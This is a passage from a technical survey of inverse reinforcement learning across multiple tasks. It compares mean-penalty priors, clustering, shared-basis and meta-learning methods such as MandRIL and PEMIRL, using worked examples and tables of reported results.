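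If the assumed variance is right, so that $d^2$ averages $t$ over many tasks, the average error is $vt/(v+t)$, which is always less than $v$. Such a prior therefore lowers the average error, though it can still raise the error on a task where $d^2$ is unusually large. We can't reliably tell from the target's own data whether it is such a task, because it has too few trajectories to estimate $d$ well.

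The calculation also shows the drawback of averaging over trajectories, as Gleave and Habryka's gradient does. Under a true prior, the trajectories' log-likelihoods add up while the penalty stays fixed, so the penalty matters less as data accumulates. With averaging, a fixed $\kappa$ acts like a prior with variance $1/(n\kappa)$, which tightens with every new trajectory. In the example with a gap of 1, $\kappa = 2$ gives the same error of 0.84 at one trajectory, but at fifty the error is still 0.79, about ten times that of target-only estimation. Dividing $\kappa$ by the number of trajectories corrects this.

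### Errors in weights and losses of value

A smaller error in the weights does not guarantee a better policy. Let $F^{*}$ be the feature counts of the best policy for the true weights $\theta$, and $\hat F$ those of the best policy for the recovered weights $\hat\theta$. The suboptimality is $\theta^{\top}(F^{*} - \hat F)$. The second policy is the best one for $\hat\theta$, so $\hat\theta^{\top}(F^{*} - \hat F)$ is zero or negative, and subtracting it gives a bound:

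$$\text{suboptimality}(\hat\theta) \le (\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top}(F^{*} - \hat F)$$

An error in a weight is therefore harmless if the policies for the true and estimated weights collect equal amounts of that feature. If lava is worth −10 and the learner estimates −4, the squared error is 36, but an agent that avoids lava under both weights loses no reward.

The gold and silver tasks show the opposite case. Suppose the target is A, whose true weights are 0 for gold and 1 for silver, while the other tasks' means are 1 and 0.5. We keep the noise variance of 4 and $t = 0.5$, and assume independent normal errors. With one trajectory, shrinkage cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 0.84 for gold and to 0.25 for silver. But the target-only estimate correctly ranks silver first 64% of the time, and the shrunk estimate only 14% of the time, because its error, though smaller, usually favours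 gold. With fifty trajectories, both estimates rank the metals correctly about 99% of the time.

A prior that is too tight can yield weights that look excellent and still send the agent to the wrong metal. The return of the resulting policy should therefore determine how strong the prior is.

### Penalty strength on the grid

Gleave and Habryka did use return to compare penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 in the gridworld experiment. A strength of 0.1 gave the highest mean return and the lowest variance. With few target trajectories, returns at 0.01 and 1 varied widely between the five seeds. By 20 trajectories, all three settings were near-optimal.

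The variation under the weakest penalty is expected, because a learner with little prior information overreacts to whatever the first expert happened to do. In the example where each trajectory is a single choice of metal, one choice of silver puts silver ahead by about 4.2 when $\kappa = 0.01$, and one choice of gold puts gold ahead by about 4.3. When $\kappa = 1$, the leads are 0.6 and 1.2.

The variation under the strongest penalty is harder to explain. Gleave and Habryka conjecture that such a strong prior makes the result highly sensitive to the trajectories from the other tasks, but they did not test this. Each of those tasks had a thousand trajectories, so the sensitivity would have to come from cells the experts rarely visit, or from near-ties in which a small change in the mean reverses a ranking.

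The results at 20 trajectories suggest that a strength wrong by a factor of ten requires a few more demonstrations but does not ruin the result. However, they come from one map and three tasks, and the tasks had similar rewards across most of the terrain.

If you don't know the true reward, you can use the related tasks to choose how strongly to link the rewards. For each related task, you hide all but two of its trajectories, recover its reward at each candidate strength, and score the resulting policies under the reward fitted to all of that task's data. The results give a strength suited to how much the tasks differ. This method assumes that the target differs from the related tasks about as much as they differ from each other, and it gives only a rough estimate when there are just two related tasks.

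### Other assumptions about how tasks relate

The mean penalty is one of several ways to link rewards. They differ in how much the target's own trajectories still have to determine.

| Assumption | Reward of task $i$ | What the target's trajectories must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean penalty | $\bar\theta + \delta_i$, with $\delta_i$ small | Every weight that differs from the mean |
| Hierarchical prior | A draw from an unknown distribution | The same, with a learned spread |
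| Clusters | One of $K$ rewards | Which cluster the target belongs to |
| Shared basis | $\sum_j w_{ij} b_j$ | The $k$ coefficients $w_{ij}$ |
| Common part plus known part | $\theta_{*} + R_i$, with $R_i$ given | Nothing, once $\theta_{*}$ is known |

Stronger assumptions leave the learner less to estimate, so it needs fewer demonstrations if they are true, but it is also less able to recover if they are false.

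### Learning how much the tasks vary

The user of a mean penalty has to supply $t$. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the variation from the demonstrations instead. They assume that every task's reward comes from one population of rewards, and they place a prior on what that population looks like. Their simplest algorithm works by sampling:

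1. Draw a candidate population from the prior.
2. For each task, draw a reward from that population and a value for how reliably the expert chooses good actions.
3. Compute how probable each task's demonstrations are under that reward, and multiply these probabilities over all the tasks.
4. Repeat many times, then average the sampled rewards, using the products as weights.

The learner gives a high weight to a population that explains many tasks well, and then uses that population to help estimate the reward for a task with little data. If the reward for lava is similar across tasks but the reward for gold varies, the learner can infer a small spread for lava and a large one for gold, whereas a single $\kappa$ would be the same for both.

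Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the hierarchical model on randomly generated decision processes, with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, it lost less value than a model that assumed one common reward. Its advantage grew as they added tasks, while the common-reward model slowly got worse, another case of negative transfer from pooling. However, the comparison favours the hierarchical model because the true rewards came from the kind of population it assumes.

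The method needs many tasks. Two related tasks, as on the grid, give almost no evidence about the spread, so the answer would depend mainly on the prior. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a random draw gets little weight unless it explains every task at once. Gleave and Habryka consider the inference intractable even for moderately sized finite-state problems, which is one reason they used a simple penalty.

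### Clusters of unlabelled trajectories

If half the demonstrators want only gold and half want only silver, the mean reward describes none of them, and pulling each task's reward towards it is a mistake. Under a cluster model, each trajectory follows one of a few distinct rewards. This model also does not need task labels.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the example of a driver who one day wants to reach the shop safely and another day is rushing to a meeting. The user specifies the number of clusters $K$, and the algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster and refitting each cluster's reward to all the trajectories, weighted by those probabilities.

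For a new trajectory, the learner computes the same probabilities and uses them to weight an average of the cluster rewards. The best policy for this average has the highest expected return, because return is linear in the reward. One trajectory can be enough, since it only has to identify a cluster. But the result is always a mixture of rewards already found. If the target's expert has a new reward, more trajectories only change the weights on clusters that are all wrong.

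Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) uses a Dirichlet process to remove both restrictions and allows a new trajectory to have its own reward. Arora and colleagues later used a Dirichlet process to remove them too. Choi and Kim compared their method with that of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues on a simulated three-lane road with three kinds of driver. The value columns give the average value lost, in the same sense as suboptimality.

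| Method | Value lost, original trajectories | Value lost, new trajectory | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate fit for each trajectory | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Choi and Kim | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |

Giving the older method the correct number of clusters made it almost nine times worse than sharing nothing. It found 2.2 clusters on average, so it must often have merged two kinds of driver, which amounts to pooling them. Allowing six clusters made it possible to separate them, though results still varied widely between runs.

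Choi and Kim's other experiment is closer to the few-demonstration problem. On an 8-by-8 grid with three rewards, they varied the number of trajectories per reward from 2 to 12. With the fewest trajectories, both clustering methods grouped the trajectories poorly and did about as well as separate fits; they pulled ahead only as the data grew. A cluster model therefore helps most when the target has little data but the other experts have enough to make the clusters clear.

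A further problem is that the same trajectory can suit several aims. A driver who keeps to the middle lane on an empty road may be careful or in a hurry. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) report that existing methods for unlabelled data fail to learn the rewards when experts with different aims share some demonstrations (*Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*).

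### A shared basis

People's aims often combine a few concerns. Commuters, for example, weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. A shared-basis model expresses every reward as a weighted sum of $k$ basis rewards, which the learner estimates from all the tasks together. On the grid, with three basis rewards, the learner would estimate three coefficients for the target instead of 81 separate cell rewards.

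This works only if the target's reward can be built from the rewards of the earlier tasks, which is not the case for the three gridworld tasks. Suppose the learner knows the exact rewards of A and A+B and must combine them to build the reward of B, which includes gold but not silver. Both known rewards contain terrain and silver in the same proportion, so any combination that removes the reward for silver also removes the penalty for lava, which B needs. With the mean penalty, the learner starts from a worse description of B, but enough trajectories of B can correct the reward of any cell.

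*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) builds the basis from the learner's earlier experience. The agent first practises many tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning and learns a set of features that spans the possible goals in the domain. It then infers a new expert's reward from fewer than 100 trajectories. This method suits a designer who can specify rewards for practice tasks but has few human demonstrations.

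Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rewards from patterns shared by the experts' policies. They represent the policies as a table with a row for each expert and a column for each action in each state. Each entry is the action's log-probability relative to a reference action. They assume that every row combines the same $k$ patterns, fit the patterns to all the experts' choices, and convert them into rewards with a formula related to that of Cao and colleagues. The conversion takes a lot of computation but runs only once per pattern, so computing time grows slowly with the number of experts.

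Linking the rewards helps most in states that a particular expert never visited. If other experts went there, the learner can use the shared patterns to predict what this one would have done. However, those other experts must have sufficiently varied preferences. If only commuters who care about speed use a station, the learner cannot tell how price affects choices there, however much data it has from that station.

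Tran and colleagues tested this condition by removing observations, in selected states, from the experts who contributed most to one pattern. For comparison, they removed the same number of observations without regard to pattern. The error grew mainly along the targeted pattern, so variety among the demonstrators matters separately from the number of demonstrations.

The comparison of methods used three simulated problems, with 128 experts and 500 recorded decisions from each expert. The numbers are correlations between each expert's recovered and true rewards in states that expert had not visited.

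| Method | Highway driving | Four rooms | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate fits | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Pooling did poorly in these problems for the same reason it failed on the grid. Tran and colleagues built the true rewards from four hidden preferences, so their assumption roughly held by design. They have not yet tested the method on real behaviour.

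To remove potential shaping, the method also assumes that the average reward over the actions in each state is known for every task. In the two-room example, the true averages are 0 in room A and 1 in room B. A learner that assumed 0 in both would again attribute the reward to pressing buttons. The correlations don't reflect this risk, because Tran and colleagues apply the same convention to the true reward before comparing it with the learned one.

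### A common part and a known part

Sometimes the designer knows how the tasks differ. For example, a reward for parking a car is easy to write down, but a reward for courtesy to pedestrians is not. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in task $i$ as $\theta_{*} + R_i$, where $R_i$ is given and $\theta_{*}$ stands for the person's unknown general preferences. They assume that the expert is strictly optimal and that rewards depend only on the state.

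Different tasks have different total rewards but share the same unknown part, so each demonstration constrains the same $\theta_{*}$. If the learner can also choose the tasks, a few are enough. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which the expert can either stay in her current state forever or move to a reference state worth 0. She stays if $\theta_{*}(s) + R_i(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. Each demonstration shows whether $\theta_{*}(s)$ is above or below $-R_i(s)$, and the learner adjusts $R_i$ to halve the remaining range of possible values for $\theta_{*}(s)$.

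The learner can do this for every state at once. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. A strictly optimal expert's behaviour normally doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, but these demonstrations do, because the experiment compares $\theta_{*}$ with rewards of known size.

When only $R_i$ changes between tasks, $\theta_{*}$ must be restricted to state rewards. If $\theta_{*}$ could depend on actions, any potential shaping of it would leave the best policy unchanged for every $R_i$, so no choice of task rewards in one environment would identify $\theta_{*}$.

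In practice, learners rarely choose their tasks. In Amin and colleagues' other setting the tasks arrive in any order, and the person gives a demonstration only when the learner's policy loses more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a multidimensional oval, that contains all the values of $\theta_{*}$ still possible. It acts on the centre, and each correction rules out half the ellipsoid. With $d$ unknown numbers, it needs at most

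$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

corrections. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is about 270 with 5 unknowns and about 76,000 with 80, as on an 81-cell map. These are worst cases, but Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force a number of corrections that grows at least in proportion to $d$. A short list of features is therefore valuable here too.

The bound limits mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner will identify $\theta_{*}$. If the same task keeps arriving, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while learning nothing more about the person's preferences. It may then make a mistake on an unusual task. So a long record of good behaviour on similar tasks is poor evidence that the learner has the right reward.

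Glazer, Navon and colleagues tested the same split with neural networks and a simulated robot arm in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024). The known part rewarded completing a task, such as closing a drawer. The unknown part, which they call the common-sense reward, favoured moving the arm at a set speed or, in another version, using actions of a set size. They trained one network for the common-sense reward across tasks, then discarded the robot's policy and trained a new one from scratch on the learned reward.

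When the reward was learned from one task, the policy trained alongside it moved at the right speed, but a new policy did not, even on that task. The correlation between the learned and true common rewards was 0.18.

A reward learned from five target positions of one task worked for new positions but not for other tasks. New agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on the original task and 20% to 50% on others. The unknown reward was the same simple rule in every task, so the failure came from too little variety in the training tasks.

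Learning from six tasks, with five target positions each, transferred much better. On an unseen task, the new agent's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. The learned reward's correlation with the true common reward rose to 0.88. A method that tried to learn each task's whole reward reached a speed of 0.11 and completed the task 67.5% of the time, even though it had demonstrations of that task.

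Glazer and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations per task, so their result concerns the variety of tasks and is little help in judging how few demonstrations suffice. They also knew the task rewards exactly. If a designer leaves something out of $R_i$ in every task, the learner will put it into the common part. For example, if a delivery company left its drivers' deadlines out of the task rewards, the learner would treat haste as part of good driving and carry it over to tasks without a deadline.

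## Neural-network rewards learned from many tasks

On the 81-cell grid, each weight is the reward of one cell, so penalizing the distance between weights also penalizes the distance between rewards. This is not true for a robot that works from camera images. It will rarely see the same image twice, so designers usually compute its reward with a neural network, whose parameters are not themselves rewards. Gleave and Habryka point out that a small change in some parameters may change the reward a great deal, while a large change in others has little effect.

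A two-parameter network is enough to show this. Let $x \ge 0$ measure how much gold is in view, and let the reward be $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$.

| Network | $(w_1, w_2)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | $x$ |
| Q | (10, 0.1) | $x$ |
| R | (10, 0.3) | $3x$ |
| Mean of P and Q | (5.5, 0.55) | about $3x$ |

P and Q compute the same reward, but their parameters are 9 units apart. Q and R are 0.2 apart, but R's reward is three times as large as Q's. If P and Q were the rewards of two tasks, the mean penalty would pull both towards parameters that give three times the correct reward, even though their rewards are already identical.

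A learner could instead penalise differences between the networks' outputs, but it would have to choose the states at which to compare them. It would also penalise two rewards that differ only by potential shaping, although they lead to the same behaviour.

According to Liu and Zhang, the most common approach is meta-learning, which uses many training tasks to learn how to learn a new one quickly. Some methods learn initial parameters that need only a few updates to produce a good reward for a new task. Others train a single network for all tasks and give it a short code that identifies the task. The learner then infers the code from a demonstration, without changing the network's parameters.

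### Learning a starting point

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduced MandRIL, a method of the first kind. It applies model-agnostic meta-learning, a general technique for learning starting parameters, to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Let $\theta$ be the starting parameters. For each training task $i$, the learner splits the demonstrations into two groups, $A$ and $B$. Let $L_i^A$ and $L_i^B$ be the negative log-likelihoods of the two groups, so that a lower value means a better fit. The inner update adapts the reward to group $A$:

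$$\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^A(\theta)$$

The outer loss measures how well the adapted rewards fit the demonstrations in group $B$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^B(\phi_i)$$

One round of training has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of training tasks and split each task's demonstrations.
2. For each task, solve for the soft-optimal policy under the starting reward, compare its visits with those in group $A$, and update the parameters to get $\phi_i$.
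3. Solve for the policy again under the adapted reward, and compare its visits with those in group $B$.
4. Calculate how a change in $\theta$ would have changed the outer loss, and move $\theta$ in the direction that lowers it.

The inner gradient is the familiar difference in visits, multiplied by the effect of each parameter on the reward:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} \big[\mu_{\pi_\theta}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{expert}}(s,a)\big]\, \frac{\partial r_\theta(s,a)}{\partial \theta}$$

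Here $\mu$ is the expected number of visits to each state and action. If the expert visits a dirt cell more often than the policy does, the update raises that cell's reward. Because the network computes rewards from images, the update also tends to raise the reward of other cells that look like dirt, which could not happen on the grid.

Separating the two groups guards against memorising, because a starting point that let the network fit only the exact routes in group $A$ would score badly on group $B$.

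The fourth step takes the most computation. The adapted reward depends on a policy that depends on $\theta$, so the program has to differentiate through the solution of the soft-optimal equations. This requires known dynamics and a finite set of states.

### Why the average is a poor place to start

A simpler method, which Xu and colleagues call average-gradient pre-training, fits one pooled reward to the training tasks by following the average of their gradients, then fine-tunes it on the new task. This produces the reward that best fits the training tasks before any adaptation, whereas MandRIL looks for the one that fits them best after adaptation.

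An example with one weight shows how much these can differ. Suppose the best value of the weight $\theta$ is 0 in task 1 and 1 in task 2, and the losses are $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac92(\theta-1)^2$. For simplicity, both groups of demonstrations give the same loss within each task. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an update covers 10% of the distance to the best weight in task 1 and 90% in task 2.

| | Average gradient | MandRIL's objective |
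|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total loss before the update | 0.45 | 3.65 |
| Error in task 1 after the update | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Error in task 2 after the update | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total loss after the update | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The average gradient pulls the starting weight toward task 2, because that task's loss rises more steeply. But the learner adapts quickly to task 2 from any starting weight, so it gains little by starting nearby. MandRIL's objective instead puts the starting weight near task 1, to which the learner adapts slowly. The resulting weight describes the two tasks together poorly, but it is a good starting point for learning either one.

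With enough updates, both starting points in this example would lead to the right weights. But a learner with only one or two demonstrations cannot keep updating, because it would eventually overfit to them.

### The starting point as an approximate prior

Stopping after a few updates keeps the adapted reward's parameters close to their starting values $\theta$, much as a prior centred on $\theta$ would. Xu and colleagues make this precise with an earlier result that applies when the log-likelihood is quadratic in the parameters. In that case, a few gradient steps give the most probable parameters under a normal prior with mean $\theta$. The spread of this prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss.

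In one dimension, the adapted weight is an average of the starting weight and the weight that best fits the demonstrations, as it was under the mean penalty. If each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the best-fitting weight, that weight's share of the average is 10% after one update and 88% after twenty. More updates therefore correspond to a looser prior. Xu and colleagues found that results kept improving with up to 20 updates on a new task, even when they had trained the starting point with a single inner update.

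The interpretation also suggests taking more updates when there are more demonstrations. MandRIL averages visits over the demonstrations, so with a fixed number of updates, the starting point has about as much influence with twenty demonstrations as with one. For the same reason, the strength of an averaged mean penalty should fall as the number of trajectories rises.

Xu and colleagues call the interpretation a coarse approximation for deep networks, and say that the adapted parameters are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any such prior. The starting point still limits which rewards a few updates can reach, but we cannot infer from it how much the tasks are expected to differ.

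### MandRIL on maps and in houses

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks in which the learner sees an overhead image of a map. Each map has 400 cells and three objects drawn from a set of a hundred. One object is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The penalty is 8 for crossing an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. The learner trained on 1,000 tasks, then received a few demonstrations of a new one. Xu and colleagues then moved the same objects to new positions and measured the suboptimality of the recovered reward there.

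Rearranging the map tests whether the learner has identified the right objects. All the methods did well on the original map once they had more demonstrations, but most failed on the rearranged one. MandRIL did well on both with fewer than 10 demonstrations, while the alternatives overfitted until they had at least 10. The best alternative, training a new network from scratch, was the only one to catch up with MandRIL, at about 20 demonstrations. MandRIL also did best when the new task contained objects absent from all the training tasks.

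Average-gradient pre-training on all the tasks led to negative transfer, meaning the fine-tuned reward was worse than one trained from scratch. Pre-training on a single task made little difference. MandRIL benefited from the training tasks, so they evidently contained useful information that pooling and fine-tuning did not extract.

Xu and colleagues computed the experts' visits for the 1,000 SpriteWorld training tasks from the true rewards, so these visits had no sampling error. The results therefore do not show how well MandRIL would work if each training task also had only a few recordings.

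Xu and colleagues' other test used simulated houses, which the agent sees in first-person views labelled by type of object. In navigation tasks, the agent goes to an object or a room. In pick-and-place tasks, it must also pick something up and take it elsewhere, such as carrying a cup to the bedroom. The learner trained on 1,004 tasks. It was then tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in new houses, with five demonstrations of each. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by the best policy for each recovered reward. It also includes behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

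| Method | Same houses: pick | Navigate | All | New houses: pick | Navigate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Average-gradient pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 | 38.3 | 89.7 | 73.3 |
| From scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 48.1 | 89.9 | 76.5 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 56.3 | 91.0 | 82.6 |

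With the starting reward alone, the learner completed only 20.7% of the tasks in familiar houses. After five demonstrations, it completed 77.3%. As on the grid, data from other tasks helped little until the learner had some demonstrations of the target task.

MandRIL's two totals look too high, however. Each total is an average of the pick-and-place and navigation rates, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, and the task counts are the same for every method. The other rows of the table imply that navigation makes up about half the tasks in familiar houses and just over two-thirds in new ones, so MandRIL's totals should be about 72% in familiar houses and 80% in new ones. Its lead over training from scratch would then be about 6 points instead of 12 in the familiar houses, and about 3 instead of 6 in the new ones.

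MandRIL is ahead in all four combinations of task and house type. Its lead is largest on pick-and-place, at 9.9 points in familiar houses and 8.2 in new ones. On navigation, training from scratch succeeds nearly 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues explain that training from scratch is strong here because the program computes the reward at every position in the house, about 2,258 images on average. Five demonstrations therefore come with many images of places the expert did not go.

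Average-gradient pre-training also caused negative transfer in the houses, where it did worse than training from scratch in all four columns of separate rates, by 0.2 to 9.8 points. These averages cover only three random seeds, so the smaller gaps may be chance, but SpriteWorld showed the same effect. Fine-tuning does not reliably undo the harm from pooling tasks whose rewards differ.

### Continuous control and the symmetric mountain car

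MandRIL cannot handle a robot arm whose position varies continuously, or one whose dynamics are unknown. Gleave and Habryka wanted a method that could, and built one from AIRL, which estimates the gradient by running a policy in a simulator. Their method, meta-AIRL, learns a starting point for AIRL's reward network with Reptile, a cheaper relative of the technique behind MandRIL:

1. Pick a training task and copy the current starting parameters.
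2. Run several steps of AIRL on that task's demonstrations.
3. Move the starting parameters part of the way towards the result.

Reptile doesn't differentiate through the inner updates, which saves a lot of computation. With one AIRL step per round, it would be the same as ordinary joint training. Gleave and Habryka note that with two or more steps, it approximates a simplified form of model-agnostic meta-learning.

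AIRL trains a policy along with the reward, so meta-AIRL also needs a policy whenever it switches tasks. One version starts with a random policy each time, which works only if random actions reach most of the important states. The other stores a policy for each task, but these policies become outdated as the reward changes, so meta-AIRL has to return to every task fairly often.

The test problem was a symmetric version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The mountain on each side had a flag, one the goal and the other a decoy. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, reaching the decoy brought a penalty of 100, and using the engine brought a further penalty. In the fixed version, the goal was always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. In the variable version, the goal was the red flag in one task and the blue flag in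 the other, and the flags' sides changed at random between episodes.

When the side was fixed, meta-AIRL and ordinary AIRL trained on the target alone both found near-optimal policies. One trajectory is enough to show which way to drive, so training on the other task did not help. When the side varied, ordinary AIRL could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 trajectories, and meta-AIRL also failed. Reptile can learn a useful starting point only if the inner steps of AIRL make progress on each task.

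Gleave and Habryka conclude that AIRL works only when the expert's best behaviour has one mode, meaning one typical route. They conjecture that the cause is related to mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, but they did not test this. These networks train a generator to produce examples that a classifier cannot distinguish from real ones, and in mode collapse the generator produces only one kind of example. The equivalent here would be a policy that always drives to the same side.

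The reward network also often overfitted to the policy trained alongside it. Even when that policy performed well, training a new policy on the same reward failed from most random starting points. This overfitting matters more for meta-AIRL than for AIRL, because meta-AIRL transfers the reward network to the new task but not the policy.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether off-target demonstrations help or hurt. The target task was one of the two training tasks, so the learner never faced a new one. In one version of the problem, the target's own data was enough, and in the other, the underlying algorithm failed. The experiments do show that a meta-learning method can be no better than the single-task method inside it.

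### Inferring a code for the task

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) also builds on AIRL, but adds a task code $m$, a short list of numbers. Its method, PEMIRL, trains three networks. An inference network $q(m \mid \tau)$ estimates $m$ from a trajectory $\tau$, and a reward network $f(s,a,m)$ and a policy $\pi(a \mid s,m)$ both take $m$ as an input. The demonstrations need no task labels because the inference network assigns the codes.

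In each training round, the program infers codes for a batch of demonstrations and runs the policy with those codes in a simulator. It then updates the reward network and the policy as in AIRL. For a new task, the program infers the code from a single demonstration and holds it fixed, which turns $f$ into an ordinary reward function. It can then train a new policy on that reward.

Nothing described so far forces the reward network to use the code. It could ignore $m$ and learn one reward for all the tasks, which is pooling. Yu and colleagues prevent this by maximising the mutual information between the code and the behaviour that the reward produces, which measures how much an observer of the behaviour would learn about the code. Since they cannot compute it exactly, they add a tractable substitute to the objective:

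$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = \mathbb{E}_{m,\; \tau \sim p_f(\tau \mid m)} \log q(m \mid \tau)$$

The program draws a code, generates a trajectory that is soft-optimal for the reward with that code, and checks whether the inference network can recover the code from the trajectory.

Suppose there are two equally common codes, one for experts who prefer gold and one for experts who prefer silver. If the reward ignores the code, the best guess is right half the time, and the term equals $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If each expert chooses their preferred metal 73% of the time, the term rises to about $-0.58$. Its maximum is 0, reached when the behaviour identifies the code with certainty. By itself, the term would therefore exaggerate the differences between tasks. The requirement to match the demonstrations counteracts this, and Yu and colleagues also reduce the term's weight to a tenth.

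PEMIRL was tested on four simulated control problems. A point had to reach a goal in a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to walk forwards or backwards, and two robot arms had to sweep or push an object to a goal. Each problem except the ant had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with different goals. With one demonstration and unchanged dynamics, PEMIRL's policy did about as well as the best methods that imitate the expert without learning a reusable reward, so learning a reward brought little benefit in this setting. In the maze, PEMIRL's return was −7.37, compared with −6.68 for the best imitator, −5.21 for the expert and −18.15 for AIRL trained on all the tasks together.

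### A new barrier and a disabled ant

Yu and colleagues changed the dynamics after the demonstration. In the maze, they moved a barrier to the other side, so the demonstrated route no longer reached the goal. For the ant, they shortened and disabled two legs, which forced it to walk differently. They trained new policies on the learned rewards and compared their average returns with those of the original policies.

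| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Best original policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| New policy, pooled AIRL reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy, PEMIRL reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert in the changed environment | −5.37 | 331.17 |

PEMIRL's original policy also failed after the change, scoring −28.93 in the maze. But its reward remained useful. A new policy trained on it came close to the expert in the maze and reached a little under half the expert's return with the ant. Yu and colleagues explain that AIRL without a task code learned an average of the tasks' rewards, the same error that pooling produced on the grid.

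The test uses only off-target expert trajectories. The single demonstration shares the target's reward but comes from different dynamics, and the training tasks differ from the target in both reward and dynamics. The training tasks narrow the possible rewards enough for one demonstration to select among them, and the selected reward still works after the barrier moves. This result is partly due to the form of the reward network, which Yu and colleagues took from earlier work on rewards that remain valid when the dynamics change.

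The ant result is a less impressive example of inferring a new goal than the maze result, where the goals were new. There are two ant tasks, forwards and backwards, and the learner has already seen both, so it only has to work out which one the demonstration shows.

In a further test on the changed maze, PEMIRL scored −14.13 with the mutual information term and −39.24 without it, so the term is essential. PEMIRL scored −9.04 in the main results, which suggests that its performance varies considerably between runs or settings. Adding noise to the point's movements lowered PEMIRL's return to −17.39, still far above the best imitator's −30.58.

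Training a new policy on the learned reward still took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million with the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million under the true rewards. PEMIRL had already used 32 million steps to learn from the maze's training tasks.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the problem to large populations. In a mean field game, each member responds to the distribution of the others rather than to particular individuals, as drivers respond to traffic. The reward therefore depends on this distribution $\mu$, the state, the action and the task code. The learner again has no task labels, no model of the dynamics and no way to obtain more demonstrations.

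### When only the recordings of other tasks are available

MandRIL has to solve for policies in the training tasks, and PEMIRL has to run policies in them. Someone who has only recordings of those tasks may not be able to do either. Liu and Zhang give the example of robots that clean rooms with different furniture. A company may have recordings from hundreds of rooms, but it would be difficult to recreate them for another robot to practise in. Their method, MPG, uses recordings of the training tasks and runs policies only in the target environment.

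| Method | Task labels | Access to the other tasks' environments | Can the reward train a new policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | Needed | Known dynamics | Yes |
| Meta-AIRL | Needed | Simulator | Rarely |
| PEMIRL | Not needed | Simulator | Yes, in both tests |
| MPG | Needed | Not needed | No |

MPG's reward has two parts:

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,[\,p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\,]$$

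The first part, $d$, is the output of the classifier that pairs steps with demonstrations. The second part uses $p$, an estimate of how many steps the robot needs to return to a state the expert visited. It rewards the robot for reducing $p$ and penalizes it for increasing $p$.

Liu and Zhang train $p$ without measuring any distances directly. They set it to zero at states in the target demonstrations and push it as high as possible at the states that the robot visits, subject to one constraint:

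$$p(s_t) \le p(s_{t+1}) + \zeta$$

Under the constraint, a state can be at most one step farther from the expert's states than any state the robot reached from it in a single step. A state with an observed two-step route back to the expert's states can therefore have a value of at most $2\zeta$. With enough practice, $p$ approaches the length of the shortest route the robot has found.

In the experiments, $\zeta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 100$, so a step towards the expert's states increases the reward by at most 0.1. A single step away can reduce it by much more. If the robot drops a block and needs 50 steps to recover, $p$ rises by about 0.05 and the penalty is about 5. Liu and Zhang suggest that this is why the term helps in block stacking, where a dropped block is hard to recover from.

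All demonstrated states have a distance of zero, including those at the beginning of the task. The second part of the reward can therefore guide the robot back to the expert's route, but not forward along it. The classifier has to provide that direction, and it also uses most of the off-target data.

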